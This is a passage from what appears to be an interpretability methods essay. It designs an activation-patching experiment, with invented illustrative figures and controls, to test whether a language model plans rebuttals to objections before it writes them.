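4. Cut each continuation after the objection. Let the model continue from there, once with the original state at the end of unit 3 and once with the replacement.

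The last step separates the effect of the state from the effect of the wording. These invented figures show how often an objection gets an answer:

| | Original state while the model continues | Replaced state while the model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Objection written with the original state | 60% | 35% |
| Objection written with the replaced state | 40% | 20% |

When the original state is kept throughout, 60% of objections get an answer, compared with 20% when it is replaced throughout. The state therefore helps cause a rebuttal many tokens later, which meets the condition for *forward planning*. In the top row, the rate falls from 60% to 35% with identical wording, so part of the effect reaches the rebuttal through attention to the state.

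The left column tests *backward planning*. Its two cells use the same state and differ only in the wording of the objection. If the model rebuts 60% of objections from the original run and 40% of those from the altered run, the original wording helped set up the rebuttal.

The difference might be visible in the text. The sales figures from Oak Street could follow "Shop owners object because they fear losing customers", but not "Shop owners object because their suppliers could no longer deliver". A model that already planned to cite the figures would have reason to write the first version, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "like a" to lead up to "rabbit".

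If both cells in the left column were 60%, the result would not meet the condition for backward planning, even if the replacement had changed every word of the objection. Hanna and Ameisen's couplets gave this kind of result. If replies were equally common in all four cells, the experiment would show neither kind of planning at that position.

Such a null result would not rule out a plan elsewhere. Most models in the rhyme studies used information from the rhyme word instead of the line break, and a model could likewise use information from unit 1 when it writes a rebuttal. Replacing the states at more tokens would eventually produce an effect, but replacing all of them is equivalent to swapping the text, which would redirect model B too. The result is therefore informative only if the replaced states cover a small part of the prefix.

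A positive result could also mislead. The state at the end of unit 3 might represent only that the text argues strongly for one side. Replacing it could make the writing more neutral, which would reduce the number of rebuttals and change how the model words objections. Model B could then seem to meet both conditions without representing any reply in advance. Matching the two texts by genre helps prevent this, but researchers should also check that other signs of advocacy, such as further reasons and a closing call to act, remain as common after the replacement.

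Another useful control takes the replacement state from a different text in which objections usually get an answer. Rebuttals should then stay common. If they disappear, the swap has probably just disturbed the model. The reverse swap, which puts the original state into the text that seldom answers objections, would show whether that state is enough to produce a rebuttal.

It seems better to replace whole states before trying a probe's direction, since the direction that Jung and colleagues found for social events steered OLMo but not Gemma. Nainani and colleagues' "can't say" category suggests that researchers should exclude two kinds of cases. They should leave out prompts that already mention the rebuttal, because the model can read it there, as model C does. They should also leave out cases in which the altered run produces nonsense, provided that they report how many there were.

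The test needs many pairs of texts as well as many continuations. With 100 continuations in each condition for one pair, a fall from 60% to 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points, which doesn't account for differences between pairs. In Gemma 3 27B, the effect of patching at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across Ma and Rui's five pairs, and essays are likely to vary more than couplets.
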